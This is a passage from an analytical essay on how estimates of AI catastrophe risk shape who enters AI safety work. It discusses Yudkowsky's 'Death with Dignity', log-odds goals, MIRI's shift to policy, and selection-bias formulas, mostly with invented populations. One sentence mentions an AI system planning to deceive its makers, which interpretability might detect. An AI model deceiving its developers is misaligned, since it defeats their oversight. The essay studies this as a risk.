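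Shulman suggested that another doubling of all the work done so far might cut the remaining risk by 5–10%, which would make Taylor's results slightly smaller. Taylor accepted the point and added a correction to the spreadsheet. Another commenter doubted that any smooth formula could describe how talent turns into results, since some problems might be solved only by a large, well-organised group. Taylor's correction lowers k equally for everyone, whatever their risk estimate, so it brings the two cut-offs closer together without moving the peak. With the invented alternative that saves 20,000 lives a year, reducing k to a fifth would narrow the range of risk estimates at which people should enter from 3–97% to 15–85%.

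The student's calculator uses the lower end of Shulman's range, a 5% cut in risk for each doubling of the field's total work. It assumes a risk of 0.75% and a career of 3.6 years before AI makes human researchers obsolete. It also counts only 30% of a new researcher's work as additional, because someone just as good might otherwise have taken the job. With these inputs, a new researcher does as much good as someone who gives about $5.1 million a year to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends.

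The student later corrected the post, which had credited the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety. The group's 2022 estimate was 25%, and the student could not identify where the 0.75% came from. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply, and warns that other figures may be wrong. Using 25% would make the researcher's calculated effect on the risk 33 times as large, because the calculator treats impact as proportional to the risk estimate.

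That assumption makes little difference at 0.75%, but a great deal at the top of the scale. If doubling the field cuts a 1% risk by a twentieth, to 0.95%, the odds of catastrophe fall by about 5%. If it cuts a 99% risk by a twentieth, to about 94%, the odds fall to less than a sixth of what they were, and humanity's chance of survival rises nearly sixfold. Measured in log-odds, the second reduction is about 35 times as large as the first. Few people who put the risk at 99% would expect that much from a field twice the size, unless they thought the risk was high mainly because so few people were working on it. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk, so people have to supply their own assumption, and a calculator that assumes proportional cuts can never show the benefit of safety work falling as the risk nears certainty.

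Several commenters on the post thought k might not be positive. One believed that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. The student suggested allowing for this by giving safety work a 90% chance of cutting the risk by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%, for an average cut of 8%. Under the odds model, this doubt also leaves the inverted U in place, because the possible harm shrinks near 0% and 100% as the possible benefit does.

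The calculator's figures also show how pessimistic a person would have to be before they could do more good elsewhere. If each doubling of the field's work cuts the odds of doom by 5%, and the field will do about 15,000 researcher-years of work in total, then one average researcher-year cuts the odds by roughly five parts in a million. With that as k, and counting only the eight billion people alive today, someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% would estimate that a year's work saves about 9,600 lives on average. Someone at 99% would estimate about 380. The calculator assumes that GiveWell's charities save a life for about $4,000, so the person at 99% would have to donate about $1.5 million a year to do as much good. At 99.9% the figure is about $150,000, and at 99.99% it is about $15,000, which many people could afford. Allowing for the chance that someone else would have done the job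 just as well would lower all these figures, but a person at 99% would still have a strong case for entering.

Expecting catastrophe soon also lowers the value of saving lives by other means. In the calculator, a child saved by a donation at age two dies at about four if AI catastrophe comes, so the donation has only about 3% of its normal value. Someone who is nearly certain of doom within a few years should therefore place less value on malaria nets as well as on AI safety research.

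On these numbers, people who care only about saving lives have little reason to stay out of AI safety until they are well over 99% sure of doom. But people also care about their families, their own happiness and not wasting their last years. Expecting the world to end soon doesn't make an evening with their children less valuable, so these personal concerns may keep people out at much lower estimates of doom than other good causes would.

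## The view that near-certain doom is no reason to stop

Some people in AI safety expect to fail but keep working. They know the argument for spending effort where it might succeed, which Yudkowsky himself made in his dialogue about the drone company. If enough potential entrants think the same way, the number of people entering the field won't fall as risk estimates approach 100%.

### Dying with dignity

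On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He thought that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that if the more careful AI companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world a year or so later. He could see why people might struggle to keep going when doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". So he suggested that they stop pinning their hopes on survival and try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

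One of his examples was the work of Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky thought this work would at best let someone at an AI company warn that a system might be planning to deceive its makers, and that managers would go ahead regardless. He still preferred that to a world in which nobody noticed. He also thought it was better that MIRI had tried and failed to solve alignment, because otherwise people would have faced the end wondering whether one serious effort would have been enough.

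Because of the April 1 date, some readers weren't sure how much of this Yudkowsky meant. Rob Bensinger explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only two parts were jokes. One was the title, because it called an attitude a strategy. The other was an answer near the end in which Yudkowsky assures a worried reader that the whole thing is an April Fool's joke. Bensinger said the rest was an honest account of what Yudkowsky believed and how he kept himself motivated.

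Bensinger added that MIRI hadn't given up on reducing the risk and didn't require its staff to share Yudkowsky's pessimism. The five MIRI researchers who answered his 2021 survey put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. He also recalled a Financial Times report that Soares, in 2014, saw only a 5% chance of programming adequate safeguards into advanced AI. Soares became MIRI's director after that, taking on a bigger role in the field when he already expected it to fail. His hopes later rose for a time and then fell again.

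### Counting progress in log-odds

Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds earns one "bit" of dignity, or 0.69 on the natural-log scale. When the chance of survival is tiny, doubling it has almost the same effect.

Doubling the odds of survival lowers a 50% risk of catastrophe by almost 17 percentage points but a 99% risk by only about one. On Yudkowsky's log-odds scale, both gains are worth the same, so someone who cares about log-odds has as much reason to work when the risk is 99% as when it is 50%.

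This view accepts the forecast but changes the goal. A short restatement, *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, lists changing the goal as one of three options for people discouraged by the odds. The other two are changing their psychology, which is hard, and persuading themselves that something they do will make survival likely.

Yudkowsky strongly opposes that last option, acting as if a clever scheme will work on the grounds that everyone is dead if it doesn't. He warns that people who do this once tend to do it again each time they meet an unwelcome fact. If they make five such assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true (an invented figure), they are planning for a world with a one in 100,000 chance of being real. He would rather they kept working in the world as they believe it to be, so that if they turn out to be wrong about something important, they can take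 advantage of it.

### A lottery that exposes the problem

One commenter used a lottery to show that log-odds make a poor goal in themselves. Suppose one plan is equally likely to lead to a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, and another always leads to a 0.5% chance. The second plan has higher expected log-odds, but the first gives humanity a 0.55% chance overall, so anyone who wants people to survive should choose the first.

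But the log-odds of survival are −6.91 at 0.1% and −4.60 at 1%. Their average is −5.75, or a chance of about 0.32%. The log-odds at 0.5% are higher, at −5.29. Someone maximizing average log-odds would therefore choose the plan with the certain 0.5%, and lower humanity's chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that is a loss of four million lives on average.

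The ranking also depends on whether the planner calculates the log-odds before or after the lottery. Before the draw, the first plan's chance of survival is 0.55%, which is higher than 0.5% on any scale. If the planner instead calculates the log-odds after each possible draw and averages them, the first plan ranks lower. Averaging log-odds this way violates the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out.

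Judging by log-odds of survival can even give people a reason to avoid information. Suppose a study would reveal whether humanity's chance was 0.1% or 1%, without changing it. Someone who thinks the two equally likely has log-odds of −5.20 now but expects an average of −5.75 after the study, so by this measure they would rather not know. Yudkowsky, who wants people to face the facts however bad they are, could hardly accept that.

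He replied that people should aim for the highest plain probability of survival in the long run and use log-odds as a guide in the short run. He compared this to a gambler who expects to make many more bets and so stakes only part of their money each time. The gambler would refuse a 51% chance of doubling everything against a 49% chance of losing everything, even though that bet pays off on average. Similarly, someone who expects many small opportunities to improve the odds of survival, and no single big one, should take the small ones as they come.

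Small gains can add up. If humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, ten projects worth one bit each, meaning that each doubles the odds, would raise it to about 51%. The first project would add only a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth almost 17. But if any one of the ten were missing, the chance would be only 34%, so each project is worth almost 17 points if the other nine happen.

Anyone who expects the other nine projects, though, should already put the chance of survival at 34%, not 0.1%. The commenter made a similar point in reply to Yudkowsky, that if you expect to keep gaining log-odds, you should raise your estimate of survival now. So the betting argument works for people whose 99.9% is the risk if nobody does anything more, but not for people whose 99.9% already allows for everything others will do. The second group doesn't expect the other nine projects, so one bit of dignity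 from them adds only a tenth of a percentage point to humanity's chance.

Yudkowsky's account of his own effort also seems to conflict with valuing every bit of log-odds equally. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, and had partly burned himself out doing it. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. He explained that people can't work at full stretch forever, and that the times when the curve is steeper matter more. If a bit were worth the same everywhere, he would have had no reason to save his energy for the middle of the curve. He adjusted his hours roughly as someone would who wanted to make the biggest difference to the probability of survival. Because he stayed in the field, a count of who works in AI safety would miss that change.

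### Playing for the unlikely win

Some people who replied to the post agreed that one should carry on but disliked the reason. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted the strategy but objected to its name. He found it demotivating because most people take "dying with dignity" to mean a terminally ill patient accepting death.

He preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A good player who is far behind works out which cards, called "outs", could still win the game, and plays so as to be ready for them, however unlikely they are to turn up. Trying only to limit the damage almost always ends in defeat.

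Nobody knows what the outs are in AI safety, so Ladish thinks people may need to spend most of their time looking for them. They could search for new approaches to alignment, for exceptionally talented researchers, or for policies that would buy time. He admits that someone might mistake a comforting fantasy for an out. But any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it's reasonable to work on one of them even if the others seem unlikely.

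Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejected the goal as well as the name. He imagined a mother starving in a locked vault while her child, who doesn't know how to break into vaults, tries to open the door. The child could aim to make a dignified attempt or aim to free her. Turner thought that aiming to free her would produce better plans, even if the child never forgot how unlikely they were to work.

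He also argued against spending the last years at home with family and friends, because if a lucky break came, nobody would be left to use it. He thought good plans look much the same whether or not the world is probably doomed, since resources, skills and well-run institutions are useful in both cases. He would tell newcomers frankly that they were unlikely to save the world, and then advise them to master deep learning in case someone found a promising approach that needed their help.

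Turner's point about similar plans is useful to people already committed to AI safety, but it doesn't tell a nurse whether to leave nursing. Lucky breaks are a better reason to enter, but a careful estimate of doom already allows for them. Someone whose careful estimate is 99% gives lucky breaks at most a 1% chance of preventing doom. That possibility shows that work is worth something when the risk is 99%, but not that it's worth as much as when the risk is 50%.

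People can also be unsure which picture of the world is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 90% chance to a picture in which humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, and a 10% chance to one in which it is 50%. Their overall estimate of doom is about 95%. If their work would cut the odds of catastrophe by the same small fraction in both, more than 95% of its expected benefit comes from the hopeful picture, so they have good reason to choose work that would help if that picture is true. They can do this without the wishful thinking that Yudkowsky warned about, because they still give the hopeful picture only a 10% chance.

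Few people decide whether to carry on by making such calculations, and readers of Yudkowsky's post reacted to it in very different ways. One wrote that it had "finally convinced" them to try to solve alignment, because they could no longer leave the problem to the experts. Another planned to "go out swinging" if they ever came to feel hopeless, and someone replied that, in their experience, most people can't do that. These readers were already on a forum that discussed AI risk heavily, so we can't tell from their comments how common either reaction would be among people who might enter the field.

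### Changing the kind of work

Pessimists can also stay in the field by giving up one kind of work for another, as MIRI did. According to MIRI (2025), it focused mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun three years earlier had "largely failed". In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, while continuing some research and writing up its views.

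MIRI (2024) then announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, but the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking those present for their p(doom).

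MIRI thought the policy efforts in its new plan were "very unlikely to save us", but it knew of no plan with a better chance. If policy has a 2% chance of success and research has a 0.5% chance (both figures are invented), someone committed to preventing catastrophe should choose policy, even though both chances are low. Whether that person should work in AI safety at all depends on how the 2% chance compares with what they could achieve elsewhere.

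Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should do more technical work to support safety standards. A commenter questioned the pessimism itself, arguing that perhaps only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment and that many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared them to physicists who took absolute rest for granted and spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein did without it. The commenter also worried that "generalized hopelessness" would discourage people from trying. This is the futility effect on a smaller scale, because it might drive people out of alignment research even if they stayed in AI safety.

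The change has lasted. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduces a daily service of news and commentary on AI. The service covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction, and MIRI hopes this range will make readers who aren't worried about extinction more open to its views on the subject. MIRI's staff also argued in the American newspaper The Hill for a global halt, and prepared six papers on technical governance for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference.

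MIRI has also drafted the treaty it wants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes to halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. In September 2026, a year after Soares and Yudkowsky's book came out, they and Sabien offered 1,000 free electronic copies of it to celebrate "still being alive and fighting" (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, 2026). They also asked for "all hands on deck", which suggests they think newcomers can help.

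MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. Since MIRI is trying to bring about that response, its leaders can think extinction very likely without thinking their own work futile. Their move from research to policy therefore also fits the view that people go where they expect to make a difference. The period before the move is better evidence of people carrying on despite expecting doom, because MIRI kept going then without a plan it had much faith in.

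MIRI's staff were already in the field, however. People who have spent years on AI risk would lose skills, friends and a reputation by leaving. A student who puts the risk at 99% has none of these to lose and could more easily choose something else. Pessimists staying in the field doesn't prove that equally pessimistic people would enter it.

### What a flat entry curve looks like

Some reasons for working on AI safety don't depend on the chance of success. A person might feel a duty to try, be unable to stand by while their family is in danger, or prefer fighting and losing to not fighting. If people enter the field for these reasons, they should be as likely to enter when they put the chance of doom at 99% as when they put it at 60%.

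The curve can't be flat across the whole scale, because people who put the risk at 1% rarely feel that they are in a fight. Taken literally, a log-odds goal would give them as much reason to enter as anyone else, since cutting a 1% risk to 0.5% also gains about one bit. But Yudkowsky was writing for people who expect to lose. The more plausible curve rises over the lower part of the scale and then levels off. The levelling curve in the table of invented populations near the start has this shape, with 10% of people entering at both 50% and 90% risk.

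A shared cut-off would also make the curve level at the top, so the shape alone can't show why pessimists enter. People who enter because they are above a cut-off think their work will help, while those who enter out of duty may think it won't.

The curve is harder to see when people's estimates of the chance of doom affect the kind of work they choose. In the next table, which also uses invented numbers, one in ten people enters the field at every estimate from 50% up, but the most pessimistic prefer policy and campaigning.

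| Risk estimate | Enter technical research | Enter policy or campaigning | Enter the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% | 10% |

Near-certainty of doom would seem to keep people out of the field if one surveyed only technical researchers, and to draw them in if one surveyed only campaigners.

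## What each view implies for the beliefs of those who enter

If more worry always means more entry, people in AI safety should be more worried than the population they come from, however worried that population is. If people enter where they expect to make a difference, the gap should shrink as the population becomes more pessimistic, and eventually reverse. If near-certain doom is no reason to stop, self-selection should barely change the average level of worry among people who already expect to lose. Calculating the size of these effects takes some algebra and an assumption about how much people's estimates vary.

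### Selection bias as a covariance

Let x be a potential entrant's risk estimate in log-odds, and let e(x) be the entry curve, the chance that someone with that estimate enters. Write E[ ] for an average over all potential entrants. Each person counts towards the entrants' average in proportion to their chance of entering, so

entrants' mean log-odds = E[x·e] ÷ E[e].

Selection bias is this figure minus the population's mean, E[x]. Putting both over the same denominator gives

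selection bias = (E[x·e] − E[x]·E[e]) ÷ E[e] = Cov(x, e) ÷ E[e].

The covariance, Cov(x, e), is the average of the product of x and e minus the product of their averages. It is positive if people with higher estimates tend to be more likely to enter. Dividing by E[e], the share of potential entrants who enter, removes the effect of the field's size.

The formula also works in percentages. In the rising-curve population near the start, the mean estimate was 15.1% and 5% of people entered. Each person's estimate times their chance of entering averaged 0.02055, and the product of the mean estimate and the entry rate was 0.00755. Dividing the difference, 0.013, by the entry rate of 0.05 gives 0.26, the 26-point bias in the table.

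Biologists use the same formula for natural selection, with a trait such as antler size in place of the risk estimate and number of offspring in place of the chance of entering. The formula is one part of Price's equation. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is true by definition for any population, so it can't predict anything until someone supplies the curve.

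Price's equation also has a term for differences between parents and their offspring. The equivalent in AI safety is the average change in entrants' estimates after they join. The results of a survey of the field would combine this change with the selection bias.

Gardner also explains that the covariance equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best fits the relation between the trait and reproductive success, even if that relation is far from straight. If a population is spread evenly on both sides of the peak of an inverted U, the best-fitting line is flat and the selection bias is zero. The field would then have the same average estimate as the population it draws from, although it had lost most of the people at both extremes.

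### Stein's lemma

A simpler formula applies if log-odds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², where the variance measures how much people disagree. If the mean is −2.20, which corresponds to 10%, and the variance is 4, about two thirds of people have estimates between 1.5% and 45%. Real estimates may not follow a normal distribution, and an estimate of exactly 0% or 100% can't fit one.

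Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein, applies to any normal distribution and any reasonably smooth curve. Ernst, Reinert and Swan (2018), in *Stein-type covariance identities*, give it in a form that becomes, in the notation used here,

E[(x − μ)·e] = σ² · E[e′],

where e′ is the slope of the entry curve, or how fast the chance of entering rises as log-odds rise. The left-hand side is the covariance of x and e, so

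selection bias = σ² · E[e′] ÷ E[e].

*Time-Reversible Bridges of Data with Machine Learning* (2024) sets out the proof line by line, using a property of the bell curve's slope. If the curve's height at x is f(x), its slope f′(x) is −(x − μ)/σ² times f(x), so (x − μ)·f(x) equals −σ²·f′(x). The average on the left-hand side of the lemma is the integral of (x − μ)·e(x)·f(x), which is therefore −σ² times the integral of e(x)·f′(x). Because the bell curve's height falls to zero at both ends, integration by parts turns this into σ² times the integral of e′(x)·f(x). That integral is the average slope of e, E[e′].

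Ernst and colleagues note that only the normal distribution has this property for every curve. The formula for selection bias is therefore exact only if the population is normal.

The ratio E[e′] ÷ E[e] is the proportional growth of the field per unit rise in everyone's log-odds. If everyone's log-odds rose by the same small amount, each person's chance of entering would change by that amount times the slope of the curve at their estimate. Selection bias is this ratio multiplied by the variance.

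The biologist Russell Lande derived the equivalent result for evolution in 1976, showing that selection raises a trait's average if a population with a slightly higher average would have more offspring. *Novel models of trait evolution via an expansion of Lande's fitness function* (Ponciano, Godineau and colleagues, 2026) goes through the result again.

For example, suppose the variance of log-odds among potential entrants is 4, and raising everyone's log-odds by 0.1 would bring in 5% more entrants. The growth rate is then 0.5 per unit, so the selection bias is 4 × 0.5 = 2 units. A typical entrant would therefore put the odds of doom about seven times as high as a typical potential entrant would.

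The field is therefore more worried than the population it draws from only if a general rise in worry would make the field grow. If frightening news would make more people give up than join, the field is less worried than that population. This would be hard to observe, because frightening news can also bring money and jobs, which make people more likely to enter whatever their estimate of doom.

### The bias under each view

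Suppose first that entry is proportional to the risk estimate, p, as in one version of the view that more worry always means more entry. The formula for marginal impact showed that a small change in log-odds changes p by p(1−p) times as much, so p(1−p) is the slope of this entry curve. Then

E[e′] ÷ E[e] = E[p(1−p)] ÷ E[p] = 1 − E[p²] ÷ E[p].

The last fraction is the average of p when each person counts in proportion to p. That is how people count among the entrants, so it equals the entrants' mean estimate, p̄, and

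selection bias = σ²(1 − p̄).

The bias is always upward, because p̄ is below 100%. It shrinks as the entrants' mean rises, since someone who puts the chance of doom at 99% is hardly more likely to enter than someone who puts it at 90%.

If people enter in proportion to their marginal impact, the curve is p(1−p). Its slope is p(1−p)(1−2p), and dividing the average slope by the average height gives

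selection bias = σ²(1 − 2p̄).

The bias is upward while the entrants' mean estimate is below 50%, zero at 50% and downward above it.

A flat curve produces no bias. If the curve rises and then levels off, all of the bias comes from people on the rising part. The bias can be close to zero if most people are on the level part, but it can't be negative.

When the entrants' mean estimate is close to zero, the formulas for p and p(1−p) both give a bias of about σ². So if hardly anyone in a population thinks catastrophe is likely, entrants will hold much the same beliefs whether they enter because they are worried or because they want to make a difference. Neither curve can raise the mean log-odds by more than σ², so self-selection has a large effect only when people disagree a great deal.

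Both formulas contain the entrants' mean, which depends on the curve, so finding the bias for a given population takes a numerical calculation. The next table gives the results for three invented normal populations, each with a variance of 4. Each centre is a mean log-odds converted to a percentage.

| Population's centre | Bias if entry is proportional to p | Entrants' centre | Bias if entry is proportional to p(1−p) | Entrants' centre |
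|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.08 | 47% | +1.30 | 29% |
| 50% | +1.21 | 77% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | +0.53 | 94% | −1.30 | 71% |

The formulas can also be used to estimate the population's beliefs from a survey of the field. Suppose entrants' estimates average 30% and the population's variance is 4. If entry is proportional to p, the bias is 2.8 units, so the odds of doom for a typical potential entrant are about a sixteenth of those for a typical entrant. If entry is proportional to p(1−p), the bias is 1.6 units and the ratio is about a fifth. If entry doesn't depend on p, the odds are the same. The survey fits all three populations equally well, and the variance would be as hard to measure as the entry curve.

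### Why the field's average can't pass the peak

If the entry curve has a peak, self-selection can raise the field's average only so far. If the population's log-odds are normally distributed and the entry curve is symmetrical in log-odds with a single peak, the entrants' mean log-odds must lie between the population's mean and the peak. The curve p(1−p) has this shape, since it peaks at 50% and someone at 20% is as likely to enter as someone at 80%.

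If the population is centred on 10% and the chance of entering peaks at 50%, more people are at 20% than at 80%, because 20% is closer to the population's centre. Both groups are equally likely to enter, so more entrants are at 20%. The same holds for every pair of estimates equally far from the peak in log-odds: the lower estimate has more entrants. The average log-odds of each pair is therefore below the peak, and so is the average across all entrants.

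The other limit comes from comparing pairs of estimates equally far from the population's centre. In log-odds, 25% is as far above 10% as 3.6% is below it, so equal numbers of people hold these two estimates. But 25% is closer to the peak, so more of the people who hold it enter. In every such pair, people with the higher estimate are more likely to enter, even when that estimate is beyond the peak, because it is still closer to the peak than the lower one. The entrants' mean is therefore above the population's.

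When the peak is at 50%, the same argument limits the plain average of the estimates. Two estimates equally far from 50% in log-odds, such as 20% and 80%, also average 50% as percentages. If the lower estimate in every such pair has more entrants, the field's average estimate is below 50%, however widely people disagree.

Chambers and Healy's *Updating Toward the Signal* proves a more general version for a different problem, in which someone has a belief about an uncertain quantity and then receives an imprecise measurement of it. Bayes' rule weights each possible value by how well it fits the measurement, just as the entry curve weights each potential entrant by their chance of entering. If the original belief and the measurement error are both symmetrical and single-peaked, the person's new average lies between the old one and the measurement. The population therefore doesn't have to be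 normally distributed. *“Bayesian anchoring” and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes* (2024) gives a short proof by pairing for normally distributed errors.

How close the entrants come to the peak depends on the width of the curve. If the entry curve is itself bell-shaped in log-odds, with variance ω², the entrants' mean is a weighted average:

entrants' mean = (σ² × peak + ω² × population's mean) ÷ (σ² + ω²).

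*Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (Lynch, 2018) uses an equivalent formula for traits such as the size of cell components, where organisms with an intermediate value do best. For a population centred on 10% with a variance of 4, a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 50% moves the centre of the field only to 15% if the curve's variance is 16, to 25% (exactly halfway in log-odds) if it is 4, and to 39% if it is 1. The curve p(1−p) moves it to 29%, about as far as a bell-shaped curve with a variance of 2.8.

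Vaeth (2025), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, proves that this pattern doesn't depend on the bell shape. For a large class of symmetric populations, a more concentrated curve always brings the average closer to its peak. So if only people near 50% think they can make a difference, the field will cluster around 50%, but if almost everyone thinks so, the field will resemble the population it draws from.

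Impact can peak above 50%. If people expect their joint work to halve the odds of doom, impact is greatest at 59%, as the table of reductions in risk showed. That curve is also symmetrical in log-odds, so the limit rises to 59%. In the model that treats catastrophe as a monthly hazard, impact peaks at 63%, but the curve falls more slowly above the peak than a symmetrical one would, so the proof doesn't apply.

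The distribution of beliefs in the population also matters. Chambers and Healy show that without their conditions the average can end up anywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 potential entrants put the risk at 90% and 30 put it at 0.01%. Their mean log-odds corresponds to 23%. If people enter in proportion to p(1−p), the 30 sceptics have almost no chance of entering, and the centre of the field is almost exactly 90%, far above the 50% at which people are most likely to enter. A population split into two camps can therefore produce a very pessimistic field even when near-certainty puts people off.

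### When entry has a cost

So far, people who expect little impact have been less likely to enter, but some still do. Suppose instead that everyone has an equally good alternative, and that AI safety is the better choice only if p(1−p) is at least 0.09. Then everyone whose estimate is between 10% and 90% (−2.20 to +2.20 in log-odds) enters, and nobody else does.

The entrants are then a normal population with both ends cut off, which statisticians call a doubly truncated normal distribution. If a and b are the lower and upper cut-offs in log-odds, its mean is

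μ + σ × [φ(α) − φ(β)] ÷ [Φ(β) − Φ(α)], where α = (a − μ)/σ and β = (b − μ)/σ.

φ is the height of the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and Φ is the share of that curve below a given point. The denominator is the share of potential entrants who enter. The numerator compares the number of people at the two cut-offs. If more people are at the lower cut-off, entrants are on average more worried than potential entrants as a whole, and if more are at the upper one, they are less worried.

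For the earlier population centred on 10%, with a variance of 4, adding an upper cut-off lowers the entrants' centre from 35% to 33%. The lower cut-off is at the population's centre, so α is 0 and φ(α) is 0.399. The upper cut-off is 2.2 standard deviations above the centre, so φ(β) is 0.036. The share who enter is 0.486, and the bias is 2 × 0.363 ÷ 0.486, or 1.49 units. Without the upper cut-off, the bias would be 1.60 units.

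In this population, keeping out everyone above 90% lowers the field's centre by two points, because only 1.4% of potential entrants are that pessimistic. If the population were centred on 90%, that cut-off would have the larger effect of the two, and the entrants' centre would be 67%.

### A population of 1,000

Beliefs in real populations are unlikely to be exactly normally distributed, so this example uses an invented population of 1,000 potential entrants whose beliefs are not. Most put the risk at 10% or less, and a few are close to certain of catastrophe.

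| Risk estimate | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 250 | 150 | 120 | 90 | 50 | 25 | 15 |

The next table shows the field that each entry curve would produce. In the levelling-entry row, the chance of entering is proportional to p up to 50% and constant after that.

| Who enters | Mean estimate | Median | Share at 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
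| Everyone equally (the population) | 18.0% | 5% | 9.0% |
| In proportion to p | 52.8% | 50% | 41.5% |
| Levelling at 50% | 46.2% | 50% | 29.9% |
| Everyone at 10% or more | 36.6% | 25% | 20.0% |
| Only those from 10% to 90% | 34.5% | 25% | 17.2% |
| In proportion to p(1−p) | 33.0% | 25% | 13.8% |

Under every entry curve that depends on the risk estimate, the field is much more worried than the population. Even if people enter in proportion to p(1−p), the mean estimate rises by about 15 points and the share of people with estimates of 75% or more rises by half. Futility limits the bias in this population but doesn't come close to removing it.

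Losing only the people who are nearly certain of doom changes the field little. An upper cut-off at 90% removes 15 people out of 450 and lowers the mean by about two points. If entry is proportional to p, the 15 people at 99% affect the mean more, because they are the most likely to enter. Removing them lowers it from 52.8% to 48.7%, which still leaves most of the bias. Removing the 25 people at 90% as well lowers it to 42.2%.

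If entry is proportional to p(1−p) instead of p, the mean belief among entrants falls from 52.8% to 33.0%. That is about twice the drop from removing everyone at 90% or more, even though some of those people still enter under p(1−p). Most of the difference comes from the 140 people at 50% and 75%. Someone at 75% is 7.5 times as likely to enter as someone at 10% if entry is proportional to p, but only 2.1 times as likely if it is proportional to p(1−p).

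How much futility limits the field's average estimate of doom therefore depends mostly on people who think doom is fairly likely. If someone at 75% is much more eager to enter than someone at 25%, the field will be very worried, whatever people at 99% do. Yet people arguing about futility tend to discuss someone at 99%, whose decision affects the average least unless many others share that estimate.

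The median is 25% in each of the last three rows, so medians alone could not distinguish a field that near-certain people join from one they avoid. The share of the field at 99% would show the difference better. It is 8.2% if entry is proportional to p, 3.3% if everyone at 10% or more enters, and 0.2% if entry is proportional to p(1−p). But even in the first case, a field of fifty people would have only about four members at 99%, so chance could easily hide the difference.

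The formulas that assume a normal distribution can also be tested on this population. Its log-odds have a variance of 4.12, and many more of its members lie far above the average than far below it. If people enter in proportion to p(1−p), the formula gives a bias of 1.41 units, and the true figure is 1.37. If they enter in proportion to p, the formula gives 1.95, but the true figure is 2.63. The second error is much larger because entry in proportion to p favours the few people with very high estimates, whom a normal distribution doesn't account for properly.

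### If the risk is truly high

The invented population is mostly optimistic. Suppose strong evidence of danger reverses the distribution of its estimates, so that 300 people put the risk at 99%, 250 at 95%, 150 at 90%, and so on down to 15 people at 1%. The mean estimate is then 82.0%, which is also the true risk if potential entrants are right on average.

| Who enters | Field's mean, original population | Field's mean, mirrored population |
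|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 18.0% | 82.0% |
| In proportion to p | 52.8% | 89.6% |
| Levelling at 50% | 46.2% | 86.3% |
| Everyone at 10% or more | 36.6% | 83.2% |
| Only those from 10% to 90% | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| In proportion to p(1−p) | 33.0% | 67.0% |

If people enter in proportion to p(1−p), the field's average is 67.0%, which understates the danger by 15 points. Someone who assumed the field was alarmist and subtracted 15 points to correct for this would arrive at 52%, about 30 points too low.

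Excluding people who are nearly certain of doom also has a much larger effect in this population. An upper cut-off at 90% lowers the average estimate by almost 18 points, compared with two in the original population, because it excludes 550 of the 1,000 potential entrants. A higher cut-off has a much smaller effect. If people with estimates from 3% to 97% entered, as they would if their alternative career saved 20,000 lives a year, the field's average would be 76.3%, about six points below the population's.

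The curves also predict different numbers of entrants. Suppose that one in ten people who put the risk at 50% enters the field, which is another invented figure. If entry is proportional to p, the field would have 36 members in the original population and 164 in the mirrored one. If entry is proportional to p(1−p), it would have 34 in both, so a population convinced of the danger would produce no more safety workers than one that mostly dismissed it.

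## Whether a very high estimate implies that work is futile

If people enter AI safety in proportion to k × p(1−p), almost nobody who puts the risk at 99% should join. But that formula gives everyone the same k, the fraction by which one person's work cuts the odds of catastrophe, and people also disagree about k. Entry needn't fall at very high estimates if the people who hold them think their own k is large, but it should fall faster than the formula predicts if they reached 99% because they think nothing works.

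### Total risk and avertible risk

Suppose Nadia and Peter both put the risk of doom at 90%. Nadia thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody could learn to control a superintelligence in time, however many people tried, and a 10% chance that AI will be safe whatever anyone does. Peter thinks a large research effort would cut the risk to 45%. Avertible risk is the part of the estimated risk that a person thinks more work could remove, so Peter's is 45 percentage points and Nadia's is zero. Asking only for their p(doom) would not reveal this difference.

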